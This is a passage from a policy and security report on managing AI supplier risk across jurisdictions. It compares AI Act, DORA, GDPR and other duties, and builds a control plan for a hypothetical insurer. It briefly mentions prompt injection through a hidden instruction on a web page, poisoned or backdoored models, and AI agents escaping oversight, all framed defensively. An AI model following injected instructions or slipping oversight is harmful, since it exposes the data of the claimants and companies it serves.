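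The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider. The provider must usually report them to the authorities within 15 days.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can unintentionally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the original provider then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it expressly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. A buyer that may want to extend a product should check for that exclusion before signing, because it could otherwise have to prove that the system complies without help from the company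 that built it.

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely makes an organisation a model provider. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, it becomes one only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

### What AI suppliers must tell their customers

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each component supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts models among these components. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The Act doesn't require the agreement to cover notice of model changes or deletion of data, so the buyer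 still has to negotiate those terms.

Article 15's cybersecurity rules require providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential data. The protection must be appropriate to the risks, but the provider does not have to prove that a model has no backdoor. The Act's closest equivalent to an AIBOM requirement is that the provider's technical documentation must describe any third-party pre-trained systems or tools and how the provider used them.

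Article 53 covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. A model provider must give system providers enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must cover acceptable uses, the format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The insurer is entitled to this documentation because it is the provider of its own assistant. If a company only buys a finished product, the vendor is entitled to the documentation, but the company is not.

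The documentation duty mostly doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Developers of exempt models still have to publish a summary of the training content. So an organisation that downloads an open-weight model may get less documentation than a customer who pays to use a closed one.

### Dates and powers after the 2026 amendments

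The EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists it as in force, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the date as 27 July 2026. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2025: Article 53 began to apply to new models. Older ones have until 2 August 2027.
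- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers, and most transparency duties began.
- 2 December 2026: new prohibitions began, and generators of synthetic content already on the market had to start marking their output, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin.
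- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk systems built into products begin.

Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that the two high-risk dates replace 2 August 2026. The delay covers Articles 15 and 25 because they belong to the high-risk rules. One transparency duty could already affect the insurer. If the assistant talks to claimants directly, they must know that they are dealing with an AI.

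The European Commission can now demand documents from a model provider, evaluate the model, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments to the AI Act give the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Organisations that deploy a model could also lose access to it because of an order against their supplier, and the fine would not compensate them.

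System providers have little official guidance on how to satisfy Article 15. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard under the Act appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management under Article 17. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider meets the matching requirement, but holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not.

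EU member states can add their own penalties. An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 criminalises some failures to adopt safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

### DORA and financial companies

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It has no separate rules for AI, but it covers digital services, including hosted models. The financial company remains fully responsible for complying with the law. It must also keep a register of all its contracts for digital services, so the Frankfurt office has to include its model supplier.

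Every such contract must:

- describe the service and state whether the supplier may subcontract it
- name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, with notice before that changes
- guarantee the return of data if the supplier fails
- oblige the supplier to help with incidents, free or at a price agreed beforehand
- give the customer rights to terminate.

If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract also needs audit and inspection rights, tested contingency plans, and an exit plan with a transition period. These requirements help small financial companies in particular. Few could negotiate an exit clause on their own, but suppliers must offer one to support these functions in EU finance.

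DORA's technical standards also require companies to track the third-party software libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support those functions. A company that used LiteLLM in one of these services would need to track it, though the standards don't require an SBOM.

A company must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report a month after that. Incidents at suppliers count if they affect the company seriously enough. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure covers all technology, not just AI.

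DORA lets data leave the EU. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, has published non-binding guidance on applying DORA to AI. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, set out expectations in August 2025, including that insurers stay responsible for AI they get from third parties.

### Critical suppliers under DORA

EU supervisors can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly. They chose the first group partly by using the contract registers they collected from financial companies (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The group has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

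No company that specialises in AI is on the EU's list of critical suppliers to financial companies. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that regulators expect this to change. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight of these suppliers, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. If an AI company from outside the EU were designated as critical, financial companies could use it only if it set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

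The three cloud companies also rent out AI models, including models that other companies developed. An insurer that rents another company's model from them is using a designated supplier, but this doesn't give the supervisors oversight of the model's developer.

Oversight includes annual risk analyses and on-site inspections. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the EU authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, which is fewer than two for each company on the list. Customers keep all their own duties, and the small number of supervisors is another reason not to treat designation as a guarantee.

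### NIS2 and essential sectors

NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important sectors, including energy, transport, healthcare, water, cloud computing and data centres. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. Some still hadn't done so a year later (Mayer Brown, 2025), and Germany's law took effect in December 2025. A company should therefore check the law in each country where it operates.

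An organisation under NIS2 must manage the security risks in its relationships with direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's weaknesses, security practices and how it develops software. Its senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. NIS2 doesn't list contract terms, though the duty is hard to meet without some. It also doesn't mention AI suppliers specifically or restrict data transfers.

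An organisation covered by the EU's NIS2 directive must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month later. Banks follow DORA's equivalent rules instead. Insurance isn't one of the NIS2 sectors.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and SBOMs

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements (software and connected devices) sold in the EU. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for this.

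LiteLLM's second malicious release, version 1.107.0, came out on 21 October 2026, almost six weeks after these duties began. A release that puts malicious code on customers' machines fits the definition of a severe incident. The publisher's duty to report it depends on whether the software is supplied commercially, because the Act treats non-commercial open-source projects more lightly.

Most of the other requirements apply from December 2027. They include the EU's clearest legal requirement for an SBOM. A manufacturer must draw one up in a common, machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. That minimum doesn't include indirect dependencies, which is a large gap because FutureSearch received one of the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 that way. The Act doesn't require the SBOM to list models or datasets, or entitle customers to a copy, although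 authorities can demand one. Buyers who want a copy, or want the SBOM to cover deeper dependencies, have to put that in the contract.

A stand-alone hosted service generally falls outside the Act. But if a manufacturer sells an app that can't work without a model the manufacturer developed and hosts, the model may count as part of the product.

### Personal data under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides how to use personal data is its "controller" and remains responsible when a supplier processes the data. Their contract must require the supplier to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, get authorisation for subcontractors, help respond to breaches, submit to audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. A supplier that trains its own models on the data is no longer only following instructions, so it becomes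 a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

The company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The supplier must tell the company about a breach without undue delay.

Personal data may leave the EU if the Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if the company uses a safeguard such as the Commission's standard clauses. US companies can certify under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which an EU court upheld in September 2025. The EU's highest court struck down the two earlier EU–US arrangements, so it is prudent to include standard clauses as a fallback. Access from abroad also counts as a transfer, so these rules apply to claim files stored in Frankfurt if engineers in California can open them.

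### How the laws apply to one hosted service

Suppose the insurer's Frankfurt office sends medical reports to a US company's hosted model through a gateway on its own servers. Three of the EU laws apply directly. The AI Act entitles the insurer to the model's documentation. DORA sets contract terms and requires a register entry and incident reports. The GDPR also requires a data processing agreement and a legal basis for the transfer.

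If the gateway is a commercial product, its manufacturer has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Act probably doesn't cover the hosted model. NIS2 doesn't cover the insurer, but it probably covers the cloud company that runs the model's servers. A hospital using the same model would follow NIS2 instead of DORA.

These laws set different deadlines. If the insurer learns at 09:00 on a Monday that the supplier has lost claimants' data, and classifies the incident as major at noon, the first DORA report is due by 16:00 that day. The GDPR notification goes to a different authority and is due by 09:00 on Thursday. The European Commission's breach through Trivy shows that an organisation may learn of such a theft days after it happens. That delay doesn't in itself break either law, because both deadlines depend on when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

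### The United Kingdom's voluntary AI security code

The UK has no general AI law. Its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, from January 2025, is voluntary and has 13 principles, one of them on supply chains. Under the code, an organisation that uses a poorly documented model or component should record why it had to and what it did about the risk. It should also rerun security tests on any released model it plans to use. Developers should publish hashes for their model components so that others can verify them, and tell users before updating a model.

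ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, and because it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, following it creates no legal presumption of compliance. It is more useful in contracts, where a customer can require a supplier to meet numbered provisions rather than just promise "good security".

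### UK data protection and financial rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under it, the company remains responsible, needs a similar contract with its supplier and has 72 hours to report a breach. It reports breaches to the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). Data may leave the UK under an adequacy decision or with approved contract terms. The standard EU clauses aren't enough on their own, but a UK addendum can adapt them.

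UK financial companies must also follow outsourcing rules. For material arrangements, regulators expect contracts to cover data security, audits, subcontracting, continuity and exit. Companies must tell their regulators promptly about serious incidents.

Under the UK's critical third parties regime, its equivalent of DORA's oversight, the Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could harm many financial companies at once. It has now designated nine, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle came first, in July 2026. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November.

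None of the nine technology providers first designated under the UK's critical third parties regime is primarily an AI developer. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that a parliamentary committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI companies as their use in finance grows. Oversight covers only the resilience of a supplier's services to UK financial companies, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. It offers no assurance about a model's training data or behaviour. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) confirms that financial companies remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

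### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the UK's 2018 cybersecurity regulations for essential services. It had not become law by early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, some duties will not apply until further regulations are made.

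The bill would extend the regulations to data centres and to many companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical if disruption to it would seriously affect the economy or daily life, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. An AI company could be covered in any of these ways, but not simply because it supplies AI.

Regulated organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Cloud companies, IT managers and data centres would then have to identify and inform the customers probably affected. Customers would gain a legal right to a warning that now usually depends on their contracts. The warning might not come until after the full report, so a contract that requires notice within 24 hours would still be better.

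The government added a provision on AI agents in October. Miller's *Cyber security* describes it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller objects that an organisation can't lose oversight it never had, and that near misses would go unreported. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so it would benefit from wider duties, but the objection is reasonable because an organisation without logs may not know that its agent caused an incident.

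A separate plan would require medium-sized and large businesses to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours, according to Deutschlandfunk's *In Großbritannien sollen Lösegeldzahlungen öffentlicher Einrichtungen verboten werden* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the measures will go into a future National Security Bill, so this isn't a duty yet either. Unlike the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the plan could cover the insurer's London office directly.

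### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law has been fully enforceable since September 2024. A company remains responsible for suppliers that process personal data for it, and its agreement with them must set out the purpose of the processing and require notice of breaches. The company must report a breach that could harm people to SDAIA, the data authority, within 72 hours. It may transfer personal data abroad if the destination offers adequate protection or if it uses a safeguard such as SDAIA's standard clauses, and some transfers need a risk assessment. SDAIA's AI ethics principles are voluntary, and the privacy law sets no separate duties for AI suppliers.

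Financial companies face tighter limits. Under the central bank's cybersecurity framework, they should in principle use cloud services located in Saudi Arabia, and they need the central bank's explicit approval to use others. They must report medium and serious incidents immediately. The framework was written for insurers as well as banks, but a separate Insurance Authority has since taken over supervising insurers. The Riyadh office should ask that authority which approvals it needs before sending claims to a model hosted abroad.

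The United Arab Emirates has several legal systems. A 2021 federal privacy law covers most of the country and requires companies to report serious breaches immediately, but much of its detail depends on regulations that the government was slow to issue. Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own privacy laws, which are closer to the GDPR. Both laws require supplier contracts and allow data transfers with safeguards. Companies must report a breach within 72 hours in ADGM and as soon as practicable in DIFC.

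DIFC also has a binding rule specifically for AI, Regulation 10, which requires organisations to notify people when an autonomous system processes their personal data and sets further conditions for high-risk uses. The rule mainly covers transparency and accountability, so it doesn't replace a supplier contract.

The UAE restricts where banking and health data can go. Banks must get the central bank's non-objection before outsourcing a material activity, and must generally keep their main record of customer data in the country. A federal health law bars companies from storing or processing health data abroad, with listed exceptions. A clinic in Dubai that sends patient notes to a model hosted in Frankfurt could break that law even if the data is secure.

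### Israel

Israel regulates AI through existing laws and sector regulators instead of a general AI law. Its data security regulations, in force since 2018, have unusually specific rules on outsourcing. Before signing with a supplier, a company must examine the security risks. The contract must specify the data, the permitted uses, the systems the supplier can enter, and how the supplier will return or delete the data. The supplier must also report to the company at least once a year on how it is meeting its obligations.

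The company must immediately report a serious security incident to Israel's Privacy Protection Authority. Data may leave the country if the destination's law gives comparable protection or another listed condition applies, such as a contract with equivalent duties. The recipient must also commit in writing to protecting the data and not passing it on, which can be difficult with an AI supplier that uses many subcontractors.

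### South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya

Privacy laws in all three countries make the deploying organisation responsible for its suppliers and require a written contract with them. None of these laws contains a duty specific to AI suppliers. Nigeria comes closest, because in a 2025 directive on applying the law, its regulator told organisations to build data protection into AI and other emerging technologies.

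South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act requires a supplier to tell its customer immediately if it has reason to believe someone has accessed personal data without permission. The customer must then inform the regulator and the people affected as soon as reasonably possible. Data may leave South Africa if a law or contract protects it adequately, or if the person it concerns consents. The company may first need the regulator's authorisation to send health data to a country without adequate protection, which could affect medical reports from the Johannesburg office.

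That office must also follow a joint cybersecurity standard for banks, insurers and other financial companies, which has been in force since June 2025. The standard covers risks from outside suppliers and requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours of classifying it as material.

Nigerian companies have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a breach that could put people at risk. The central bank expects banks to report cyber incidents within 24 hours. Companies may send personal data abroad if the destination country protects it adequately or if another listed ground, such as consent, applies. Technology guidelines call for government data to stay in Nigeria, but no equivalent general rule applies to private companies.

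Kenya also has a 72-hour limit for reporting breaches, and a supplier should warn its customer within 48 hours where practicable. The customer's 72 hours start when it becomes aware of the breach, so waiting for the supplier's warning doesn't shorten them. A separate cybercrime law gives operators of computer systems 24 hours to report attacks to a national committee, whether or not personal data is involved. Data may leave Kenya with suitable safeguards, but sensitive data also requires consent. Some processing of national importance, such as civil registration, must use a server in Kenya or keep a copy of the data there.

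### The four questions compared

Regulators in several of these countries set the details in circulars, so a company should confirm deadlines and approvals with its own regulator. The table covers the main rules, and more than one may apply to the same company.

| Jurisdiction and status | Who remains responsible? | What must the contract contain? | How soon must someone report? | May data leave? |
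|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (binding, with high-risk rules from December 2027) | The system provider for the system, and the deployer for how it uses it | For high-risk systems, the information and help that component suppliers owe the provider | Usually 15 days, for high-risk systems | The Act doesn't restrict it |
| EU, DORA (binding) | The financial company | Listed terms, with audit and exit rights for important functions | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | Yes, if the contract names the countries |
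| EU, NIS2 (binding through national laws) | The regulated organisation | No fixed list | 24 hours, then 72 hours | NIS2 doesn't restrict it |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act (reporting binding now, most other duties from December 2027) | The manufacturer | Nothing specific | 24 hours, then 72 hours | The Act doesn't restrict it |
| EU and UK, GDPR (binding) | The company, and the supplier for its own duties | A data processing agreement | 72 hours | Yes, with an adequacy decision or safeguards |
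| UK financial company (binding rules and supervisory expectations) | The company | For material outsourcing, terms on security, audits, subcontracting and exit | Promptly | Yes, if the company and its regulators keep access |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not law) | The regulated organisation | Depends on later regulations | 24 hours, then 72 hours | The bill isn't a data transfer law |
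| Saudi Arabia (binding) | The company | The purpose of processing, and breach notice | 72 hours for personal data, and immediately for many financial companies | Yes, with safeguards, though financial companies may need approval |
| United Arab Emirates (binding, varies by zone) | The company | Data processing terms | Immediately under federal law, and 72 hours in ADGM | Often, but with strict limits on health and bank data |
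| Israel (binding) | The company | Listed security terms and a yearly report | Immediately, for serious incidents | Yes, with comparable protection or another listed basis, and a written commitment |
| South Africa (binding) | The company | Security duties | As soon as reasonably possible, and 24 hours for material incidents in finance | Yes, but some health data needs authorisation |
| Nigeria (binding) | The company | Data protection duties | 72 hours, and 24 hours for banks | Yes, on a permitted basis |
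| Kenya (binding) | The company | Processing only on instructions | 72 hours for personal data, and 24 hours for cyberattacks | Yes, with safeguards, except for some data of national importance |

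## Choosing and running controls across several jurisdictions

Few organisations can afford every control that the risks from their AI suppliers might justify. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which contains the eight-country guidance, leaves each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment. A simple way to start is to ask what each component can execute, what data or credentials it can access, and how quickly the organisation could replace it.

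### Ranking the insurer's components

The hypothetical insurer can score each component of its claims assistant from 1 to 3 on each question:

- Execution: 3 if it runs as a program on the insurer's machines, 2 if an agent reads its text or follows its decisions, otherwise 1.
- Reach: 3 for keys to several systems, 2 for claimants' data, otherwise 1.
- Replacement: 3 if it would take more than a week, 2 if more than a day, otherwise 1.

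| Component | Execution | Reach | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gateway | 3, runs on the insurer's servers | 3, holds keys for every model supplier | 2, a few days | 8 |
| Security scanner in the build pipeline | 3, runs on build machines | 3, can read publishing and cloud keys | 1, the insurer can switch it off | 7 |
| Hosted model | 2, its answers can set off the tools | 2, receives claimants' details | 3, over a week without a tested alternative | 7 |
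| Email tool | 3, runs on the insurer's servers | 2, handles claimants' emails | 1, staff can send emails themselves | 6 |
| Search model | 1, only ranks documents | 2, reads claim files | 2, a new model has to index every document again | 5 |
| Web reader | 3, runs on the insurer's servers | 1, sees no claim files if it runs separately | 1, staff can look up prices | 5 |
| Bought dataset | 2, the assistant reads its text | 1, reaches nothing | 2, a few days to load another supplier's prices | 5 |

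When components have equal totals, the one with more reach comes first, because an attacker with stolen keys can damage systems unrelated to the assistant.

The scanner is ranked where it is because it runs outside code next to some of the insurer's most powerful keys, which is how Trivy exposed LiteLLM's publishing account. Its position may still look odd, since it isn't an AI product, claimants never deal with it, and the insurer installed it to improve security. The risk is also easy to reduce. If the insurer moves the scanner to a build machine with no keys, its reach score falls to 1 and its total to 5. The hosted model's total also falls to 5 once the insurer has a tested alternative it can switch to the same day.

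Adding scores is crude, and a difference of one point means little. The scores also leave out how likely an attack is, though for the gateway, the evidence on likelihood supports the high rank. Microsoft (2026) describes a compromised LiteLLM gateway where attackers collected secrets, read the database and installed a cryptocurrency miner. They probably got in through flaws in the internet-exposed gateway, so a gateway needs protection even if nobody tampers with its releases.

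The ranking should be specific to each use of AI. In *The AI Supply Chain Risk*, Durbin (2026) recommends stronger governance for a tool that affects a company's operations than for one that summarises meeting notes. The same hosted model could therefore rank near the top when used in claims and near the bottom when used in marketing.

### Evidence on which controls reduce losses

Breach studies and insurance claims provide more evidence on ordinary security controls than on controls made for AI. For example, none of the studies below measures the effect of hash checks or AIBOMs.

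Sources disagree on how often suppliers are involved in breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts third-party involvement at 48% of breaches, up 60% in a year. The data covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 policy years of the cyber insurer's own data, attributes only 14% of claims to customers' vendors and clients. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since At-Bay counts cases where the attacker got in through the vendor or client, while Verizon counts breaches that involve a third party. The broker Willis studied 5,500 claims from 95 countries and also found that vendors cause a growing share of losses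 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had data breaches. About one in five reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The 92% needs a comparison because most organisations lack these controls, with only 40% reporting that they used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures describe the same sample and the same controls, about 31% of organisations without the controls had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with them.

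That gap is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't measure the controls' effect. A company that has just had a breach is more likely to judge its controls inadequate, and a company with good access controls probably takes other precautions too.

IBM, which sells security products, also links extensive use of AI and automation in security to lower breach costs. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) found that each breach cost extensive users $1.93 million less than organisations that use none, against an average cost of $4.99 million. In Canada, the difference was CA$3.41 million, almost half the average cost of a breach, according to IBM's *Canada's Data Breach Costs Hit Record High as Attacks Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The tools alone are unlikely to explain these differences, since organisations that can afford them probably also have more staff and better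 plans. The same Canadian study found that a supply chain compromise added CA$368,000 to the cost of a breach, about 5% of the average and more than any other factor.

The evidence for round-the-clock monitoring is somewhat better, though it comes mainly from companies that sell it. At-Bay examined claims from a 2025 campaign by the ransomware group Akira. About 60% of victims had leading software for detecting attacks on their computers, but the only ones that avoided full encryption also had people monitoring it day and night. At-Bay didn't report how many victims that was. A benefit is at least plausible, because two-thirds of the attacks happened at night or at weekends. Sophos commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to study 282 claims from 232 organisations. Sophos' report on the study, *Quantifying ROI*, found that organisations with a managed monitoring service had the most predictable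 recovery times. Every organisation in the sample already used multi-factor login, so the study can't be used to estimate how much multi-factor login helps.

Insurers' claims trends are poor evidence that any control works. Coalition's average claim fell 19% to $116,000 in 2025, and the insurer credited better security and faster response, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At-Bay's average claim rose to a record $221,000 in the same year. Neither figure comes from a small sample, since each covers over 100,000 policyholders or policy years, but the two insurers have different customers and policies.

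At-Bay also found that ransomware claims that included a payment for business interruption averaged $510,000, three times as much as those without one. Part of that difference is the payment itself, which counts towards the claim.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that cyber insurers sometimes reduce harm by improving their customers' security, though scholars generally doubt this. Over eight years, the best quarter of large US cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims and related costs as a share of premiums) 29% lower than the market on average. According to the paper, accurate pricing can't fully explain this difference. However, the paper lists careful selection of customers as one of the causes, and an insurer that turns away risky companies improves its own results without making anyone safer.

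Investigations of individual incidents come closer to showing cause. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* describes work by Daniel Woods, who read forensic reports as well as claims. Stolen credentials and missing multi-factor login were the root cause of around 40–60% of incidents, and most of the rest came from known flaws the victims hadn't fixed. An investigator can see that an attacker used a password to get in, but the attacker might have found another way in without it.

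Most of the insurers' detailed evidence comes from the US. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) found that small companies in Europe and the UK make claims about as often as small US companies, while larger ones make far fewer claims than their US counterparts. Lessons from US claims therefore probably apply better to a small firm in London than to a large one.

### A sequence for the first year

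The evidence favours starting with ordinary access controls and saving the more specialised AI controls for later. Access limits also help whichever component turns out to be bad. The insurer's sequence could look like this:

| When | Control | Owner | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | List where the gateway, models and tools run, and which keys each holds | Head of IT operations | A colleague picks five running systems at random and finds all five on the list |
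| First month | Move the scanner away from the publishing keys, and replace broad keys with narrow ones | Cloud manager | Someone tries each old key and it fails |
| First month | Require multi-factor login for administrators, and close the gateway's management pages to the internet | Network manager | A test from outside can't reach the pages |
| First month | Fix versions by hash and delay new releases by three days | Head of software development | A test build rejects a file with the wrong hash |
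| First quarter | Copy logs to an account that the assistant can't reach | Head of security | Someone with the gateway's keys tries to delete the copies and can't |
| First quarter | Set up a direct route to a second model supplier, with its own key | Head of claims technology | Claims staff work for a morning with the gateway switched off |
| First quarter | Restrict whom the email tool can write to, and separate the web reader from claim files | Product manager for the assistant | A hidden instruction on a test page fails to produce an email |
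| First quarter | Agree notice and deletion terms with suppliers | Head of procurement | A test notice from each supplier reaches the person on call |
| First year | Run only models and images that the insurer has approved and signed | Head of software development | An unsigned test image won't start |
| First year | Test both model suppliers in every language the insurer uses | Head of claims | Results for both suppliers are less than a month old |
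| First year | Move one small service to another supplier | Owner of that service | The old supplier confirms deletion, and its access to the insurer's systems fails |

Each proof is a test that would fail if the control were missing, so a closed ticket isn't enough. If someone at LiteLLM had tried the exposed master key in May, they would have found within seconds that it still worked.

One named person should own each control, even when several departments do the work. Durbin warns that a legal review may cover data terms but miss operational dependencies, and that a security team may monitor the systems but not the AI's prompts and outputs. Durbin also recommends giving each use of AI an owner who can tell the board what the system does and which suppliers it depends on.

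The insurer should keep the copied logs for at least a year. Breaches through a business partner or supplier took an average of 258 days to identify and contain in IBM's 2026 data, according to Cycode, a software security company. Logs deleted after 90 days would be gone long before a breach of average length was contained.

Organisations can't always introduce controls in order of risk, because some controls have fixed deadlines. For example, the Toronto office may need its model inventory ready by May 2027 for Canada's Guideline E-23, even though the inventory will prevent few attacks.

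### A shorter version for an organisation with no security team

A small organisation does best to reduce the number of things it has to look after. One manager can own the whole list:

1. Buy the business version of a finished AI product, and turn off training on company data.
2. Avoid running an AI gateway. Attackers exploited one LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, as SC Media reports, so somebody has to be ready to install fixes at any time.
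3. Turn on multi-factor login everywhere, and remove old accounts and unused connections.
4. Let ordinary software update itself.
5. Set a spending limit on every AI account, so that a thief with a stolen key can't run up an unlimited bill.
6. Keep a backup that nobody can delete from an everyday account.
7. Print one page with each supplier's contact details, the steps for cancelling its access, the regulator's reporting address and instructions for doing urgent work by hand.

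To prove that the page works, someone who didn't write it should use it once a year to cancel a test key.

For most small firms, installing fixes late is probably a bigger danger than automatically installing a malicious release. Verizon found that 31% of breaches start with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Larger organisations delay updates in case a release is malicious, but a firm where nobody reads security advisories won't know when a fix is too urgent to delay.

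The rest of the list is ordinary advice with reasonable support. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends multi-factor login, security terms in contracts and the removal of inactive accounts to protect against a supplier's breach. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reconstructed 45 incidents to assess the basic controls in a British government-backed scheme and some additional ones. In nine of the incidents, all ransomware cases, backups could have helped the victim recover, though this is a judgement about what would have happened rather than a comparison of firms with and without backups.

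### One strict standard or a common base

A multinational can apply its strictest rule in every country, or set a common base and let each region add to it. The case for one strict standard rests on three premises:

1. Rules can be ranked from loose to strict on a single scale.
2. A company that meets the strictest rule therefore meets all the others.
3. Doing more than the law requires costs less than keeping track of the differences.

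The premises hold fairly well for technical controls. No country where the insurer operates forbids it to check hashes or cancel old keys. All seven cities also share one gateway, which is a strong practical reason to be strict. If the São Paulo office persuaded the IT department to leave the gateway's management pages open to the internet, claimants in Frankfurt would be exposed too.

The first two premises don't hold for data location. Suppose the Riyadh office's regulator requires Saudi claims to stay in Saudi Arabia. Storing all claims in Frankfurt would break that requirement. Storing them all in Riyadh would meet it, but would transfer every German claim out of the EU. Neither requirement is stricter than the other, and no single location satisfies both without further approvals or safeguards.

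The insurer could instead store every claim in the country where it arose. This single rule would require seven sets of servers. It would also remove some protection, because the Riyadh office would have no backup outside the Gulf and the insurer would have seven gateways to search and repair after an attack. Most of the seven countries have no law requiring this, so the third premise fails as well.

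A single standard can cover only part of incident reporting. The insurer can set one internal deadline, such as telling the legal team within an hour, but it can't send everyone the same report because the authorities, forms and thresholds differ. If it reported every incident to every regulator within four hours, it would send many reports that no regulator had asked for, often before it knew whose data was involved.

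A common base with additions relies on two assumptions, that most controls work the same way everywhere and that the legal differences are few enough for named people to track. Both are reasonable for seven cities, though the second gets weaker with every new country. The main danger is that regional teams will treat local rules as a reason to do less. The insurer can prevent this by letting regions add requirements but not remove them, and by requiring head office to approve any exception where local law conflicts with the base.

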